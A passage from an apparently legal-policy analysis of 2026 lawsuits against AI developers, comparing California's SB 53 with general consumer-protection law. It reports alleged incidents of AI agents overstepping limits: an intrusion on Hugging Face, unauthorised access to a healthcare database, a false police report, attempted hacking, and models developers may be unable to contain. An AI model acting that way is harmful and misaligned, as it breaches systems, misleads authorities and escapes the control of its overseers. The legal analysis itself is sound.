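Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to halt development of the most advanced models. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

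The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, which Bot Mutiny lists as:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence beyond it
- releasing powerful models that carry a catastrophic risk
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

Recent incidents support the claims about hacking and escape. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence mostly concern future dangers, and for these the nonprofits rely on company leaders' own warnings. For example, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such a remark helps show that a company foresaw a danger, but not which practice creates the danger or what precaution would have been enough.

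The Unfair Competition Law doesn't define catastrophic risk, so the judge would have to decide how probable and how large a disaster must be before building a model becomes unlawful. SB 53 at least specifies the size. If a developer showed that a model had a one in a million chance of killing 60 people, the judge would have no figure to compare that with under the nonprofits' theory.

Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. A nonprofit worried about human extinction may find that difficult. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that they want an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A judge who agreed that one company had tested its models carelessly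 could still refuse to halt development at four others.

Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. General law therefore exposes several of the same companies to claims that they broke the law both by continuing AI development and by planning to slow it. Both claims could succeed, because a company might have to take precautions by itself but still be forbidden to coordinate them with competitors.

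### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, personally on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit mainly concerns people who use ChatGPT. Claims Journal reports that the state alleges OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children by addicting them, offering guidance on self-harm and giving information to school shooters.

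PPC Land counts ten claims. Five rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, one of them through the federal law on children's online privacy. The others are negligence, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, defective design and failure to warn. None of the ten requires a minimum number of victims. Harm to one teenager could be enough for the negligence claim if a court found that it happened because OpenAI left out a reasonable warning, but the same event would be far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under California law.

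Florida is seeking permanent orders against the alleged practices and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier said the penalties could total billions of dollars. A $2 billion penalty would require a court to find at least 200,000 violations, so Uthmeier presumably expects to count individual users or conversations as violations. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled on that motion by mid-November.

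Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. The title of a 17 October Associated Press report, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, indicates that the suits also cover agents that hack. The states are seeking penalties and want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

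That order would be stricter than anything in the three state AI laws, and far less clear. People don't agree on how to test whether a model is aligned with human values, or on whose values count. Under SB 53, a company can at least read its own framework to see what it has to do.

### A developer's challenge to a law's wording

Companies can also challenge a law in court as too vague to obey. On 29 December 2025, xAI brought such a challenge against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. AB 2013 does not define harm, so the case can only suggest how a court might treat a similar challenge to SB 53.

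xAI did plead vagueness. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists it as a due process claim under the Fourteenth Amendment, beside claims that the law compels speech and takes property without compensation. In its motion to suspend the law, xAI argued both that the wording was too vague and that disclosure would "eviscerate" its trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. These complaints don't fit together very well. If xAI couldn't tell what the law required, it couldn't be sure that complying would give its secrets away. But a company might reasonably fear that an enforcer would choose the most demanding reading.

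Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in early March 2026. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

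The judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not hold the state AI transparency law constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The AI Law Wiki overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold such a law. xAI has appealed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The vagueness claim is therefore still open.

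A developer that challenged "materially contribute" before any enforcement would probably face the same objection to relying on hypotheticals. It would do better to wait until a regulator had applied the phrase to an actual incident, or to collect evidence that its own engineers and lawyers could not agree on what to test. xAI's case is weak evidence that vague wording leads to lawsuits, because the company had a strong commercial reason to fight disclosure even if the law had been clearly worded.

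### Would the suits have come anyway?

One argument against narrow AI laws is that they push disputes into broader, less predictable law instead of reducing them. California v. OpenAI seems to be an example. California's emergency office found that the state's frontier AI law did not require the intrusion to be reported. Three months later, the state's Attorney General sued over the same event under a general ban on unfair business practices.

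The competing explanation is that such suits would have been filed anyway, because SB 53 leaves general law in force. An Attorney General can use the Unfair Competition Law against an AI company, as against a car dealer, whether or not the legislature has passed an AI law.

The timing of the lawsuits supports the rival explanation, because private plaintiffs were suing OpenAI before SB 53 took effect. In an amended complaint from December 2025 (Tech Justice Law, 2025), Allan Brooks accused the company of rushing a defective product to market at the expense of vulnerable users. A later California case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), similarly blames the design of GPT-4o for a user's near-death. SB 53 gives neither these men nor the four nonprofits a right to sue, so even a far broader definition of catastrophic risk would have left them all relying on general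 law.

Vinyas compares suits by eleven states: California, Florida, Texas and the eight that sued in October. Of these, only California has a law like SB 53. One of the three states with such a law has therefore sued, as have ten of the 47 without one. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but the ten states show that a state may sue under general law even when no narrow AI law restricts it. The federal government has no frontier AI law either, but the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny.

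Most of these cases concern harm to chatbot users, which SB 53 was never meant to cover, so they are less informative about escaped agents. Yet Vinyas finds that most of the other states also call unsafe testing itself unfair or unconscionable. Those states reached the same theory as Bonta even though they had no narrow AI law to get around. Consumer protection law has worked against technology companies before. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the October suits as following an approach that won $942 million from Meta.

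The displacement argument is more convincing as an explanation of which claims California brought than of why it sued. Suppose SB 53 had required developers to report every loss of control, even without an injury. If OpenAI had failed to report 80 such incidents, the state could have sought up to $80 million in penalties by proving only that the incidents happened and were not reported in time. Bonta would have had a strong reason to include that claim. Under the actual definition, the state has to argue about nuisance, fairness and what the public understood from OpenAI's statements. But Bonta would probably have used the Unfair Competition Law as well, to get a court order, and a wider definition would then have added a simple claim to the case without removing the complicated ones.

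The Commission is using the AI Act, which has broad definitions, for similar incidents in Europe. This fits the displacement argument, but Europe may not provide the missing comparison, because the choice of law may reflect who enforces it. An American attorney general can choose among many statutes, while the Commission's AI Office exists to enforce the AI Act and has no general power over unfair business practices. European users could still sue in national courts, whatever the Commission does.

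General law is less predictable than narrow statutes in some respects but not all. Nuisance and unfairness leave judges wide discretion, and the requested orders range from better safeguards to a complete halt. Deception is more familiar, and a company can avoid most of the risk by not promising what it doesn't do. SB 53 has not been very predictable either, since OpenAI called the relevant sentence of its own framework ambiguous.

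General law also limits the damage a narrow definition can do, because victims and states can still use it to bring claims over events the definition excludes. But if Congress passed an AI law that replaced state law, including general consumer protection law, an enforcer might have no claim at all over such an event.

New York may provide a better test after its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its new office could issue a rule requiring reports of lost control that caused no injury. If the state then brought those cases under the Act while California kept using its Unfair Competition Law, the difference would be hard to explain except by the definition.
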